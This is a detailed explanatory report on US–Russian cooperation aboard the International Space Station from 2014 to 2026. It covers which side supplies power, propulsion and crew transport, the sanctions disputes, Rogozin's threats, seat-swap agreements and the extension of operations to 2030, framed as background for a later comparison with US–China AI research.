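# US–Russian cooperation on the International Space Station, 2014 to 2026, and what it suggests about US–China AI research

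## What the United States and Russia each supply to the station

The International Space Station (ISS) is a research laboratory about 415 km above the Earth, run jointly by the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. Crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000. Roscosmos, Russia's state space corporation, controls the Russian segment from Moscow, and NASA controls the connected US segment from Houston. The two countries kept the station going through the Crimea sanctions of 2014 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2026 they agreed to continue through 2030. That record bears on whether the United States and China could keep up joint research on artificial intelligence while competing over it, but the lesson depends largely on why the partnership lasted. One explanation is that neither side can fly the station alone, though how far that is true varies by function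 and has changed over the years.

### How Russia joined, and on what terms

The United States had been planning a station called Freedom with its allies since 1984, and Russia wanted a successor to its own station, Mir. Both plans failed for lack of money, and Wikipedia's *Politics of the International Space Station* traces the joint project to their merger in 1993, when relations were good. The United States and its partners invited Russia to join on 6 December 1993, and Russia accepted eleven days later. American shuttles flew to Mir as preparation. The first module, Zarya, was launched in November 1998. Russia built it and the United States paid for it, according to *Orbiting Awkwardly*, a history of diplomacy aboard the station.

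The governments signed their agreement in Washington in January 1998. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, published the full English text under the title *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). The agreement entered into force between the United States and Russia on 27 March 2001, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. It gives the United States the "lead role" in overall management, but each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the modules it registers (Article 5) and must keep its own modules working (Article 10). Russia therefore controls the engines on its modules, despite the United States' lead role.

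Under Article 28, any partner state may withdraw at any time, for any reason, on one year's written notice. The partners must then try to agree on terms, but the withdrawal takes effect even if they fail. Only Canada has specific duties if it leaves. It must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian robotic equipment, and must hand over drawings, software, spares and tooling on request. Russia has no such duty, even though the annex makes Russia and Europe, not the United States, responsible for raising the station's orbit. Russia could therefore give notice and, a year later, have no specific obligation to provide engines. The exit clause probably does not explain why the two sides have stayed together.

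### Who supplies what

The American solar arrays produce almost all of the station's **electric power**, PBS Wisconsin reported. NASA's *The International Space Station*, a set of questions and answers last updated in July 2024, says only that US power "augments" the Russian segment's own supply. Batteries cover the dark part of each 90-minute orbit, so if the Americans cut the supply, the Russian crew would have to start switching off equipment within hours.

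**Communications** are also mostly American. Under the agreement, the United States and Russia each provide a primary network, but in practice NASA's relay satellites serve the whole station. Russia's own ground stations and satellites provide less continuous coverage. Without the American link, controllers in Moscow could still contact the station, but with gaps from the first orbit.

**Reboost**, the firing of engines to raise the station's orbit, has been mainly Russia's job. Drag from thin air lowers the station a little every day. New Space Economy's *How ISS Reboosts Raise Orbit and Affect Station Structure* (2026) explains that a forward push speeds the station up, which raises the opposite side of its orbit. The push comes from engines on the Russian segment or on Progress, Russia's uncrewed cargo ship, which also brings the segment its propellant, according to SciTechDaily. The same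 engines move the station out of the way of debris. Without them, the station would immediately lose the ability to avoid debris, though it would stay in orbit for months.

**Crew transport** now has two suppliers. Russia flies Soyuz, and NASA buys seats on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which was certified in 2020. Boeing's Starliner, which NASA ordered at the same time as Crew Dragon, is still not certified, according to NASA's inspector general (NASA OIG). Each country can now launch its own crew, but they swap seats on the two ships so that both have someone aboard. Astronauts and cosmonauts do not train to run each other's segments unaided, so only a segment's own crew is fully trained to respond if its equipment fails.

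The ships that bring crews to the station stay docked as lifeboats. On 5 June 2026, NASA's crew sheltered in a Dragon during work on leaks in the Russian segment (Spaceflight Now, *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule*, 2026). In an emergency, a crew needs its lifeboat within minutes, but NASA OIG (2024) found that NASA has no ship ready to launch immediately if a docked one is seriously damaged.

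**Cargo** arrives on Russia's Progress and on two American spacecraft, SpaceX's cargo Dragon and Northrop Grumman's Cygnus. The crew lives partly off stored supplies, so a missed delivery doesn't cause shortages right away. Dragon and Cygnus both depend on a single rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, and only Dragon can bring experiments back to Earth, according to NASA's Office of Inspector General.

### Why the gyroscopes need thrusters

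The US and Russian halves of the station depend on each other most for controlling attitude, the direction in which the station points. According to Air & Space's *How Things Work*, the station turns four degrees a minute, or once per orbit, to keep its antennas and windows facing the ground. Drag and the swivelling of the big solar arrays keep disturbing its attitude, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Space Station Steering* notes that these disturbances build up.

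American gyroscopes usually keep the station correctly oriented. Each is a heavy spinning wheel in a frame that motors can tilt. Tilting the wheel twists the station the opposite way, using electricity but no propellant. However, the wheels only store the unwanted rotation (strictly, the angular momentum). If outside forces keep twisting the station in one direction, the wheels tilt further until they can no longer compensate. Russian thrusters then push on the station by expelling propellant while the gyroscopes return to a useful position. The thrusters also take over during dockings, when the loads are too abrupt for the gyroscopes.

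NASA says the station needs continuous attitude control. If the thrusters stopped and nothing replaced them, the gyroscopes would eventually reach their limits, and the antennas and solar arrays would drift out of alignment. This would probably happen well before the loss of altitude became dangerous.

### How long the orbit would last

The European Space Agency's *ISS Reboost* (2022) puts the station's loss of altitude at about 100 m a day. The air thickens on the way down, so the station would fall from 415 km to 120 km, where re-entry is more or less immediate, in far less than the around eight years it would take at a constant rate.

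A better estimate lets air density grow exponentially as altitude falls. If the station starts at altitude $h_0$ and sinks at a rate $r_0$, its rate at a lower altitude $h$ is roughly

$$r(h) = r_0\, e^{(h_0-h)/H}$$

where $H$ is the drop over which density rises by a factor of about 2.7. Near the station's altitude that is around 60 km. Adding up the time spent at each altitude gives a total of about $H/r_0$, so 60 km divided by 100 m a day is 600 days, or a little over a year and a half. Half of that time goes on the first 42 km, and everything below takes the other half.

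This rough figure falls within NASA's range. NASA's *International Space Station Deorbit Analysis Summary* (2024) gives one to two years without reboosts, depending on solar activity, which swells the upper atmosphere. A photo caption in *Boosting the ISS*, from the German space agency DLR, puts the loss of altitude at close to 250 m a day in the years when Europe's ATV cargo ship was flying. Starting at that faster rate, the same calculation gives about eight months.

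If Russian engines stopped, NASA would have between several months and two years to find another way to raise the station's orbit. It could not use all of that time, because the lower the station sinks, the more drag it meets and the more propellant it needs to recover. The station weighs more than 400 tonnes, and an uncontrolled fall would endanger people anywhere under its path, including in Russia.

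### What American ships can now replace

In its July 2024 answers, NASA still credited Russia with "all of the propulsion". Demonstrations have made that outdated, at least for altitude. Cygnus made the first of these in June 2022. Its engine shut down after five seconds on the first attempt, as NASA (2022) reported, but it adjusted the orbit successfully later that month, according to Engadget's *NASA reportedly had contingency plans for Russia's ISS exit last year*. This added little independence, because Cygnus needed the Russian segment to hold the station's attitude during the burn and did not carry enough propellant for sustained use.

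SpaceX's Dragon can also raise the station's orbit. It first did so in a test on 8 November 2024 (*SpaceX Dragon cargo capsule boosts ISS higher above Earth in key test*). In August 2025, a cargo Dragon arrived with a dedicated set of engines and tanks in its trunk, and it fired those engines five times between September and December. The last burn, on 29 December, lasted more than 19 minutes and raised the low point of the orbit by 1.9 miles and the high point by 1.6 miles (NASA, 2025). The average rise of 2.8 km offsets four weeks of orbital decay at 100 m a day.

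The whole kit can add about 9 metres per second to the station's speed, a SpaceX manager says in *SpaceX’s latest Dragon mission will breathe more fire at the space station*, and a colleague on the programme equates that to one and a half Progress ships. At this altitude, raising the station by one kilometre takes about 0.56 metres per second, so one kit can raise it 16 km. That offsets roughly 160 days of orbital decay at the slower rate and 64 days at the faster one. Maintaining the station's altitude this way looks expensive but feasible. NASA would need two or three such Dragons in a year of slow decay and nearly six in a year of fast decay, not counting manoeuvres to avoid debris.

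NASA's published accounts of the Dragon burns describe only altitude changes, which do not show that Dragon can back up the gyroscopes that control the station's attitude, or orientation. Boeing assigned a team of engineers in 2022 to work on controlling the station without Russian thrusters, according to one of the sources in KSL's *NASA game-planning contingencies for space station amid tensions with Russia*. Two years later, NASA still said that any change to the propulsion arrangements would need considerable new hardware and software, time and money. In March 2026, NASA's *Staying in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) proposed a government-owned Core Module that would attach to the station and supply propulsion, refuelling and power, before later separating to form a new station. The module might provide the needed attitude control, but it was still a proposal when the congressional auditor, GAO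 (2026), described NASA's plans as "in flux" that spring.

SpaceX is also building the US Deorbit Vehicle, which is related to the Dragon kit but larger, to push the station into a remote part of the ocean at the end of its life. NASA chose it after studying the use of up to three Progress ships and deciding that they left too little margin for safety. NASA's *International Space Station Transition Plan* gives 57 metres per second as the change in speed needed for a controlled deorbit, more than six times what the 2025 kit can deliver.

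NASA's inspector general said in a 2024 report that developing the deorbit vehicle in five and a half years was "unrealistic", given that comparable programmes take about eight and a half, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Lack of Redundancy for ISS Operations*. In *The Future of Low Earth Orbit*, Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, complained that NASA had paid for the vehicle out of the station's operating budget and flown fewer crew and cargo missions as a result. *Этот космический корабль уничтожит МКС* (Jin, 2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that NASA nevertheless now expects delivery in the second half of 2028, launch in mid-2029 and deorbit at the end of 2030.

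Even on that schedule, the Americans need Russian help to bring the station down. GAO describes a descent that begins in 2028, a year or so before the new vehicle arrives, in which drag and manoeuvres by the Russian segment lower the station. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that planners also assumed Russia would provide two Progress ships. At that point Russia had committed to the station only until 2028.

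### Whether Russia could run its half alone

At first sight, Russia looks better equipped to run a station alone. Its main module, Zvezda, has flight control, propulsion, life support and living quarters, and the segment around it can support up to six people, according to Defense Media Network. Together with the Soyuz crew ships and Progress cargo ships, the segment provides most of what a small station like Mir needs.

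But the Russian segment is attached to the US segment, and NASA's analysts write that crews cannot easily take the station apart because of the many connections inside and outside it and the software the two halves share. If the US segment stopped working while still attached, Russian engines would have to push the mass of both segments. They would also have to control the whole station's attitude with propellant instead of electrically powered gyroscopes, and the station would have much less power. Russia could perhaps keep a crew alive this way for a while, but it is hard to see why it would want to. According to Wikipedia, Russia plans a station of its own that would reuse parts of the present one, but it would first have to build new parts and separate the existing ones.

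NASA officials have mostly described the two countries as dependent on each other. Administrator Charles Bolden told a House subcommittee in March 2015 that neither could operate the station without the other, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Happens If Russia Abandons the International Space Station?* Kathy Lueders, NASA's head of space operations, was slightly less absolute in AFP's *NASA exploring ways to keep ISS afloat without Russian help* (2022), saying that operating the station alone would be "very difficult". In 2026 a contributor to Aerospace America argued that the station can operate "with or without Russia" in the near term, though only with added capabilities and more risk. This shift roughly matches changes in the hardware, since Dragon has made the United States less dependent on Russia for reboost, while Russia has gained no comparable alternative to American power.

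### Dependence by design and by accident

Under the plan from the 1990s, the United States would supply power and gyroscopes in exchange for Russian propulsion. NASA considered building a backup. One proposed American propulsion module would have held 9,808 kg of propellant, more than the roughly 7,000 kg the station uses in an average year, according to Wikipedia's *ISS Propulsion Module*, but it never flew. The United States chose not to pay for an alternative to Russian propulsion while the station was being assembled.

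The reliance on Soyuz had a different origin. The original plan was for both countries to carry crews, and they did for the station's first decade. When NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 with no replacement ready, Soyuz became the only way for anyone to reach or leave the station, and Russia could charge for the seats. The shuttle could also control the station's attitude independently of the Russian segment, as slides by Boeing (2009) show, whereas Europe's ATV took its commands through Zvezda. After 2011, the United States therefore depended more on Russian thrusters than the designers had intended.

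NASA ended its dependence on Soyuz for crew flights by paying Boeing and SpaceX to develop alternatives. The contracts, signed in 2014, were initially worth $6.8 billion in total, and NASA had a certified crew ship six years later. Russian propulsion has been slower to replace, partly because a substitute for the thrusters has to work with the station's control system, while a new crew ship only has to dock.

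## The Crimea sanctions and the trampoline remark, 2014 to 2021

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, and the United States began imposing sanctions. One of the first Russians it sanctioned was Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the space and defence industries. His responsibilities included the Soyuz spacecraft, which was then the only way for American astronauts to reach the station.

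### What the United States cut off

On 2 April 2014, NASA's head of international relations, O'Brien, told staff to stop dealing with Russian government representatives (*Suspension of NASA contact with Russian entities*, 2014). The order covered travel, visits, bilateral meetings, email and video calls. It exempted work on running the station, and staff could still attend multilateral meetings held outside Russia where Russians might be present.

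The exception for the station covered most of NASA's dealings with Russia, according to CBS News' *Space station exempt from ban on NASA-Russia contact* (2014), and the memo apparently passed on a State Department order to many agencies. John Logsdon, a space policy scholar, told the Associated Press for *NASA cuts ties with Russia except on space station* (2014) that cutting off the station as well would have ended it. That month NASA finalised the purchase of six more Soyuz seats for $457.9 million, as Clark (2014) reported in *NASA's latest Soyuz seat procurement may be its last*.

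On 28 April 2014, the State Department announced that it would refuse export licences for high-technology defence goods that added to Russia's military capabilities, and would move to revoke existing ones (Psaki, *United States Expands Export Restrictions on Russia*, 2014). The Commerce Department also tightened licensing of high-technology goods and put 13 companies on its restricted list (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Announces Expansion of Export Restrictions on Russia*, 2014). Licensing mattered to Russia's launch business because even European satellites needed American permission to fly on Russian rockets if they contained American electronics.

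Rogozin replied on Twitter that, having looked at the sanctions on Russia's space industry, he suggested the United States deliver its astronauts to the station with a trampoline. *Russia's Deputy Prime Minister on Twitter* (Kramer, 2014) dates the tweet to Tuesday 29 April. SpacePolicyOnline reported it in *Rogozin Warns Sanctions Could Boomerang, Suggests Trampoline for Sending Astronauts to ISS*, written the day after the export limits, but its *Rogozin Gets Down to Work as New Head of Roscosmos* (2018) gives the date as 24 April. The 29 April date is more likely, since the tweet seems to answer the export limits. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was developing a crew capsule for NASA, replied "No trampoline needed". SpaceX first flew astronauts to the station six years later.

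### What Rogozin threatened on 13 May

Rogozin made more specific threats at a press briefing two weeks later. The Russian government's English transcript is on a Japanese science ministry page, MEXT's *ISSを巡るロシア要人の発言について*. Two of his statements matter most here:

- Russia planned to use the station "exactly up to 2020", although NASA wanted to continue until 2024.
- Russia would stop supplying and servicing its RD-180 rocket engines unless the United States guaranteed that it would use them only for civilian launches. The RD-180 powered the first stage of the Atlas V, a rocket that launched many American military satellites.

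He also threatened to shut down American GPS ground stations in Russia because the United States would not host Russian equivalents. That dispute began before Crimea, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Says No to Russian Rocket Engines for Military Launches*.

Much of the press wrongly reported that Russia was throwing the Americans off the station. Vox's headline had Russia "kicking NASA out" in 2020, and Mashable's said that Russia wanted to ban the United States from it. Dreier (2014) corrected these reports in *No, Russia Did Not Just Kick the U.S. Out of the Space Station*. Rogozin never said that Russia would bar American astronauts or stop flying them. According to the transcript, he promised that Russia would "not hamper the operation of the ISS in any way", and the head of the Russian space agency, Oleg Ostapenko, called the station "immune to sanctions".

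Even the 2020 date was less of a threat than it sounded, because Rogozin was declining to extend a commitment rather than breaking one. The White House had proposed the extension to 2024 only that January, and none of the other partners had officially accepted it. NASA said that Russia had not officially notified it of any change.

### What happened next

Crew flights continued. A Soyuz was due to bring a crew home on the night of the briefing, and Dreier confirms that it did. By June the two agencies were adding joint experiments, Bodner (2014) reported in *Russia and U.S. Boost Space Station Cooperation, Despite Earthly Disputes*. They were also finalising the medical programme for a year-long flight by the American Scott Kelly and the Russian Mikhail Kornienko. A Russian biomedical official said that American colleagues had informally described the sanctions as "just a courtesy to Washington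 bureaucrats". Yury Karash, a Russian space analyst, was less impressed, telling Bodner that the two countries were doing more with existing equipment but not designing anything new together.

**Engine deliveries** continued too. Dreier had expected Russia to carry out this threat, at least for a while. But on 20 August a Russian cargo plane landed in Alabama with two RD-180s for United Launch Alliance (ULA), the maker of the Atlas V. Clark (2014), in *Russian RD-180 rocket engines delivered to ULA*, reported that Rogozin's ban had apparently never become official policy, and that the manufacturer was speeding up deliveries at ULA's request. According to SpaceNews, Rogozin had justified the deliveries in July by saying that Russia wanted to design more powerful engines and "we need free money".

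A US court had come closer than Russia to stopping the engine trade. In a lawsuit brought by SpaceX, a judge temporarily banned engine purchases in case they broke the sanctions on Rogozin. She lifted the ban on 8 May, after the US government assured her that the purchases did not. Rogozin complained at his briefing that the United States "wants to keep those areas it's interested in" while cutting the rest. His complaint was fair, but Russia was also keeping trade it wanted by continuing to sell the engines.

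**The 2020 deadline** took longest to resolve. The Moscow Times reported that, because of the Ukrainian crisis, the Russian agency still lacked permission late in 2014 to confirm that it would stay. In December Russia postponed the decision. On 24 February 2015 the agency's science and technical council backed using the station until 2024. Russia would then detach some of its modules to form its own station (Spaceflight Now, *Russian space agency endorses ISS until 2024*). Russia had accepted the date NASA wanted, nine months after Rogozin rejected it.

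### Why Russia stayed

One explanation is the money NASA paid for Soyuz seats. Reports from 2014 give different prices, mostly because they refer to different contracts. NASA paid about $71 million a seat under a 2013 deal for flights in 2016, and about $76 million under the April 2014 deal for flights in 2017. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2019) gives the best overall figures. It counts 70 seats for flights between 2006 and 2020, at a total of about $3.9 billion. Seat prices rose from $21.3 million to $86 million and averaged $55.4 million. NASA's station manager, Mike Suffredini, blamed Russian inflation for the increase, but Russia's position as the only seller from 2011 probably also contributed.

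At 2016 prices, six seats brought Russia $424 million a year. On 26 May, Rogozin gave this income and the Russian space agency's reputation as reasons not to quit (Voice of Russia, *Russia may carry out joint astronautic projects with China*, 2014). The income explains well why Russia kept flying Americans in 2014, but it doesn't explain well why Russia agreed to stay until 2024. NASA was planning to switch to American ships at the end of 2017, so Russia could not count on selling seats after 2020. Rogozin also said that the station took a third of the Russian agency's budget and brought in very little.

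Russia's shortage of money fits the 2015 decision better. The economy had weakened, partly because of the sanctions, and Russia could not afford to run a station alone. In Delany (2015), *Feud on Earth but peace in space for US and Russia*, the Russian space expert Vadim Lukashevich said, "The answer is because we had no other option." If he was right, the sanctions helped to keep Russia in the partnership. This is only one analyst's account, but the state of Russia's hardware supports it. The proposed Russian station would have used three modules that were still on the ground. One of them, the Nauka laboratory, was originally due to launch in 2007 but had been delayed to 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Retaliates Against U.S. Space Program in Response to Sanctions*.

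Russia's crews also had nowhere else to go. Dreier argued at the time that Russia had no other human spaceflight programme, so leaving would have meant giving up both the investment and the income. Rogozin talked of projects with China or India, but the agency's council endorsed the existing station followed by a Russian one. Russia needed money to build another destination, so its lack of money and its lack of a destination are two parts of one explanation. Unlike seat income, this explanation also covers the years after NASA stopped paying for seats.

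Rogozin did claim that the Russian segment could operate without the American one, but not the reverse. Logsdon doubted the first half of that.

### How the United States reduced its dependence

NASA used the suspension of contacts to strengthen its case for funding American crew ships, which it had been working on with companies since 2010. The first flights had already slipped to 2017 after Congress approved less money than the agency requested. NASA's public statement of 2 April, reproduced with O'Brien's memo, said in effect that Congress could either fully fund the ships or keep "sending millions of dollars to the Russians". It added that fuller funding would have had the ships flying by 2015.

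Later in 2014, NASA signed fixed-price crew contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Both companies ran late. In a SpaceX drop test in April 2019, for example, three parachutes failed and the test sled was lost. Because of the delays, NASA kept buying seats from Russia. The Office of Inspector General counted 12 extra seats, at a cost of about $1 billion, for the period after 2017, when the American ships should have been flying.

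Russia, meanwhile, planned for the Americans to succeed. It cut Soyuz launches from four a year to two, and for part of 2020 the station had a crew of three, only one of them American. In May 2020 NASA bought one last seat as insurance, paying $90.25 million and promising to carry 800 kg of Russian cargo, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Roscosmos Agree on One More Soyuz Seat*. NASA had by then bought 71 seats for a total of about $4 billion.

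Crew Dragon made its first crewed flight that same month, launching on 30 May with Robert Behnken and Douglas Hurley and docking the next day. Chris Cassidy, the only American on the station, welcomed them aboard with the cosmonauts Anatoly Ivanishin and Ivan Vagner, according to NASA (2020). "The trampoline is working!" Musk said after the launch. Rogozin was by then head of Roscosmos. NASA and Roscosmos planned to swap seats without payment from then on.

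Replacing the RD-180 took even longer. In spring 2014 a House subcommittee proposed $220 million for an American engine, and by June ULA was paying for early studies. It eventually chose a new rocket, Vulcan, with engines from the American company Blue Origin (Behind the Black, *Russia hands over last rocket engines to ULA*, 2021). Russia handed over the last six RD-180s under the contract in April 2021, for a total of 122 (TASS, 2021). The last American national security launch on the Atlas V came on 30 July 2024, a decade after Congress began passing bans on the engine (Klotz, *Final NSSL Mission Flies On Atlas V, Fulfilling Decade-Old RD-180 Ban*).

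Congress ended the military use of Russian engines, which Rogozin had only threatened to do. The United States lost no engines because of his threat, but the threat strengthened the case for replacing them, and Russia eventually lost a customer it had said it needed. The United States needed six years to replace Soyuz and ten to stop using the RD-180 for military launches, so it had good reason to leave both out of the sanctions in the meantime.

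### The anti-satellite test of November 2021

On 15 November 2021 Russia hit one of its own defunct satellites, Cosmos 1408, with a missile. The impact created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and probably hundreds of thousands of smaller ones, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Response to Russian Anti-Satellite Test* (2021). Flight controllers woke the station's seven crew members and sent them to their return ships as the station passed through the debris, according to *NASA chief Bill Nelson condemns Russian anti-satellite test* (2021).

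Three Americans and a German sheltered in Crew Dragon. The fourth American, Mark Vande Hei, was in the Soyuz with the cosmonauts Anton Shkaplerov and Pyotr Dubrov, according to The Independent's *NASA boss slams Russia for ‘reckless’ weapons test*. They stayed there for about two hours. Roscosmos said afterwards that the station was in the "green zone".

Russia's test endangered everyone aboard the station, including its own cosmonauts, which Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, called "unthinkable." Both governments had been careful to protect the station from their sanctions in 2014, but the test is strong evidence that having people aboard doesn't make a government careful in general. Cooperation on the station continued, and US Space Command kept offering its debris-tracking data to every spacefaring country, including Russia.

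## The invasion of Ukraine and the announced withdrawal, 2022 to 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. President Biden announced sanctions the same day and said they would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. As in 2014, the United States made an exception for the station, and NASA said the new export controls still allowed civil space cooperation with Russia. Four Americans, two Russians and a German were aboard at the time.

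### Rogozin's threats and Vande Hei's flight home

Dmitry Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, replied to Biden on Twitter within hours. He asked who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe if the United States blocked cooperation. He added that it might also fall on India or China, but that it did not fly over Russia. In fact, the station's orbit reaches 51.6 degrees north and crosses a strip of southern Russia. The station did rely on Russian engines to stay up, but without them it would have taken many months to come down. His warning also applied only if the United States ended the cooperation, which it had just chosen not to do.

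On 2 March Rogozin said that if the Americans stayed hostile, "we will return to the question of the existence" of the station, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ISS Cooperation Still Standing, But Will it Survive Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2022). Soon afterwards a Russian state news agency posted a video, labelled "comic", that Roscosmos had made. In it, the cosmonauts Anton Shkaplerov and Pyotr Dubrov wave goodbye to the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei, and an animation shows them detaching the Russian segment and leaving without him. Vande Hei was due to fly home with them on a Soyuz at the end of the month.

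Vande Hei landed on schedule in Kazakhstan on 30 March 2022 with two cosmonauts. He and one of them, Dubrov, had spent 355 days in space, then the longest single spaceflight by an American. Three days later Rogozin said that normal relations on the station would return only when the partners lifted their sanctions completely, and that Roscosmos would soon propose to the Russian government a date for ending cooperation. The partners kept the sanctions in place, and Russia remained in the program. Early in the crisis, NASA's Kathy Lueders had said that controllers in Moscow and Houston were working just as they had three weeks before.

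### The joint projects that ended

Most other space cooperation between Russia and the West collapsed within weeks. SpacePolicyOnline listed many of the breaks in early March, and the European Space Agency (ESA) made its final decisions on Moon and Mars missions with Russia in the following months.

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| ExoMars, a European rover due to fly on a Russian rocket and lander in September 2022 | ESA suspended the work in March and ended it in July |
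| Luna-25, 26 and 27, Russian Moon missions with European instruments | ESA withdrew in April. Russia flew Luna-25 without the European camera in 2023, and it crashed |
| Launches for OneWeb, a British satellite internet company | Rogozin demanded that Britain sell its stake and guarantee no military use. OneWeb suspended its launches with 36 satellites days from lift-off |
| Soyuz launches from French Guiana | Russia withdrew all 85 of its staff |
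| Rocket engines for American companies | Russia stopped selling the RD-181 and servicing the RD-180. Rogozin suggested that the Americans fly on "broomsticks" |
| eROSITA, a German instrument on a Russian space telescope | Germany put it into safe mode |
| Venera-D, a Russian Venus mission that NASA might have joined | Rogozin ruled out working with NASA |

These breaks help explain why the station survived, because they involved the same war and some of the same partners. ESA dropped Russia from its Mars mission but kept working with Russia on the station, so goodwill between the agencies is unlikely to explain the station's survival.

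Mutual dependence does not fully explain why cooperation on the station continued either. ESA left ExoMars even though its rover could not reach the Martian surface without Russia's rocket and lander, and Russia had no other Mars mission to join. The immediate result was that the rover stayed in storage in Italy. This delayed the mission by years and cost a lot of money, but it put nobody in danger. Germany could also safely switch off its eROSITA telescope by radio command and leave it in orbit.

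The station has to run continuously because its crew needs power and air, its attitude needs constant control, and without engines it would eventually fall. A partner that left would therefore have lost a great deal immediately. Customers who gave up Russian commercial launches lost much less. OneWeb had a new launch contract with SpaceX less than three weeks after suspending its Russian flights. Northrop Grumman took longer to move its Cygnus cargo ship from a rocket with Russian engines to SpaceX's Falcon 9.

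Some work on the station ended too. Rogozin stopped the joint German–Russian experiments, which neither side needed to keep the station flying. In July 2022, after ESA finally ended its ExoMars partnership with Russia, he ordered cosmonauts to stop using a European robotic arm on the Russian segment. But on 21 July, six days after Rogozin lost his job, the cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev and ESA's Samantha Cristoforetti made a spacewalk together to work on the arm.

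### What "after 2024" meant

NASA and Roscosmos had their worst public quarrel over the station in July 2022, but reached a new agreement the same month. On 4 July Roscosmos published photographs of its three cosmonauts holding the flags of the Russian-backed separatist regions of Luhansk and Donetsk. NASA rebuked Russia for using the station to support the war. On 15 July the two agencies announced that they would start swapping seats on each other's spacecraft. President Putin dismissed Rogozin the same day and replaced him with Yuri Borisov, a deputy prime minister.

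Borisov told Putin at a meeting on 26 July that Russia would meet its obligations to its partners but had decided to leave the station "after 2024". He said Russia would be starting to build its own station by then. Many news reports treated this as notice that Russia would leave in 2024 or soon after.

Borisov had only declined to promise that Russia would stay past 2024. The partners had agreed to operate the station until then, and before the invasion they had been discussing an extension to 2030. Rogozin had similarly refused in 2014 to go beyond 2020. Borisov gave no departure date, and Russia did not send the written notice that the station agreement requires a year before any withdrawal. NASA said it had received no official word. Within a day or so, Lueders told Reuters that Russian officials wanted to stay until their own station was running, which they then expected in 2028.

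Sergei Krikalev, a former cosmonaut who ran human spaceflight at Roscosmos, cleared up most of the confusion at a NASA briefing on 4 August. He suggested that something had been lost in translation. Russia had said it would not leave before the end of 2024, he said, and "after 2024" could mean 2025, 2028 or 2030, depending partly on the station's technical condition. Krikalev had an interest in reassuring his hosts, but his reading turned out to be right.

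### How seat swaps work

In a seat swap, a NASA astronaut flies on Soyuz and a Russian cosmonaut flies on an American spacecraft, and neither agency pays the other. NASA had wanted seat swaps since Crew Dragon began flying in 2020, but the agencies had no general agreement for two years.

The station normally has a crew of seven, four of whom arrive on Dragon and three on Soyuz. If one ship has to leave early, everyone who came on it usually leaves too. If Russians flew only on Soyuz and Americans only on Dragon, an early departure would take home all of one country's crew and leave its segment without anyone fully trained to run it. Swapping one seat on each ship keeps at least one American and one Russian on the station, whichever ship leaves. It also keeps both countries represented if an accident grounds one type of spacecraft for months.

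The first seat swap began on 21 September 2022, when Frank Rubio of NASA launched on a Soyuz with Sergey Prokopyev and Dmitri Petelin. Anna Kikina launched on a Dragon on 5 October. She was the first Russian to fly on a Dragon and the first to fly on any American spacecraft since 2002.

Rubio's Soyuz soon had the kind of failure that makes a second type of ship useful as a backup. On 14 December 2022, while Prokopyev and Petelin were preparing for a spacewalk, it began spraying coolant into space. Roscosmos blamed a micrometeoroid, which it said had made a hole less than a millimetre wide. Without coolant, the cabin could have become dangerously hot and humid during a return with three people aboard. In January, Roscosmos decided to send an empty Soyuz as a replacement.

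Until a replacement Soyuz arrived in late February 2023, Rubio and the two cosmonauts had only their damaged Soyuz as a lifeboat. In January the crew moved Rubio's seat liner to the docked Dragon so that he could return as its fifth passenger in an emergency. The two cosmonauts would still have used the Soyuz, which would have stayed cooler with only two people inside. The damaged Soyuz landed without a crew in March. Rubio and his crewmates stayed until September, and his 371 days in space broke Vande Hei's American record for a single spaceflight.

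It helped that the two countries' ships were docked at the same station and that their controllers could plan a joint evacuation. The swap agreement itself did not fix anything, since Russia had to supply the new Soyuz. Russia has since had its own reasons to value seats on Dragon. A Soyuz launch in November 2025 damaged the only pad that Russia was using for crews. Lapointe (2026) reported in *Ukraine Strikes Rocket Factory Critical to Russia's Space Program* that a Ukrainian missile strike in August 2026 damaged the plant in Samara that assembles Soyuz rockets.

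The swaps have continued under short agreements. In August 2026 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti quoted NASA's Dana Weigel as saying that the agencies usually agree to them for a year to a year and a half at a time. Dmitry Bakanov, who has led Roscosmos since 2025, had said in July that the swaps would continue until the station closes. In a statement carried by Lenta.ru on 12 November, NASA's Joshua Finch confirmed that the agencies had renewed the agreement that month. He gave the same reason as in 2022, that the swaps keep people aboard who are trained for essential maintenance and spacewalks. Short renewals let either side stop the swaps without leaving the station, but neither has stopped them so far.

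### From 2024 to 2028 to 2030

In April 2023, NASA announced that Russia had confirmed its participation until 2028. Nine months earlier, Borisov had told Putin that Russia would leave "after 2024". The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada had committed to 2030. In August 2025, Bakanov still gave 2028 as the end of operations, followed by work to bring the station down.

On 14 July 2026 he announced that Russia and the United States would operate the station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). He was at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan with Jared Isaacman, the first NASA administrator to visit in eight years, according to the Associated Press report *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch* (ABC News, 2026). They had come to see the American Anil Menon launch on a Soyuz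 with Dubrov and Kikina, who had both taken part in the events of 2022.

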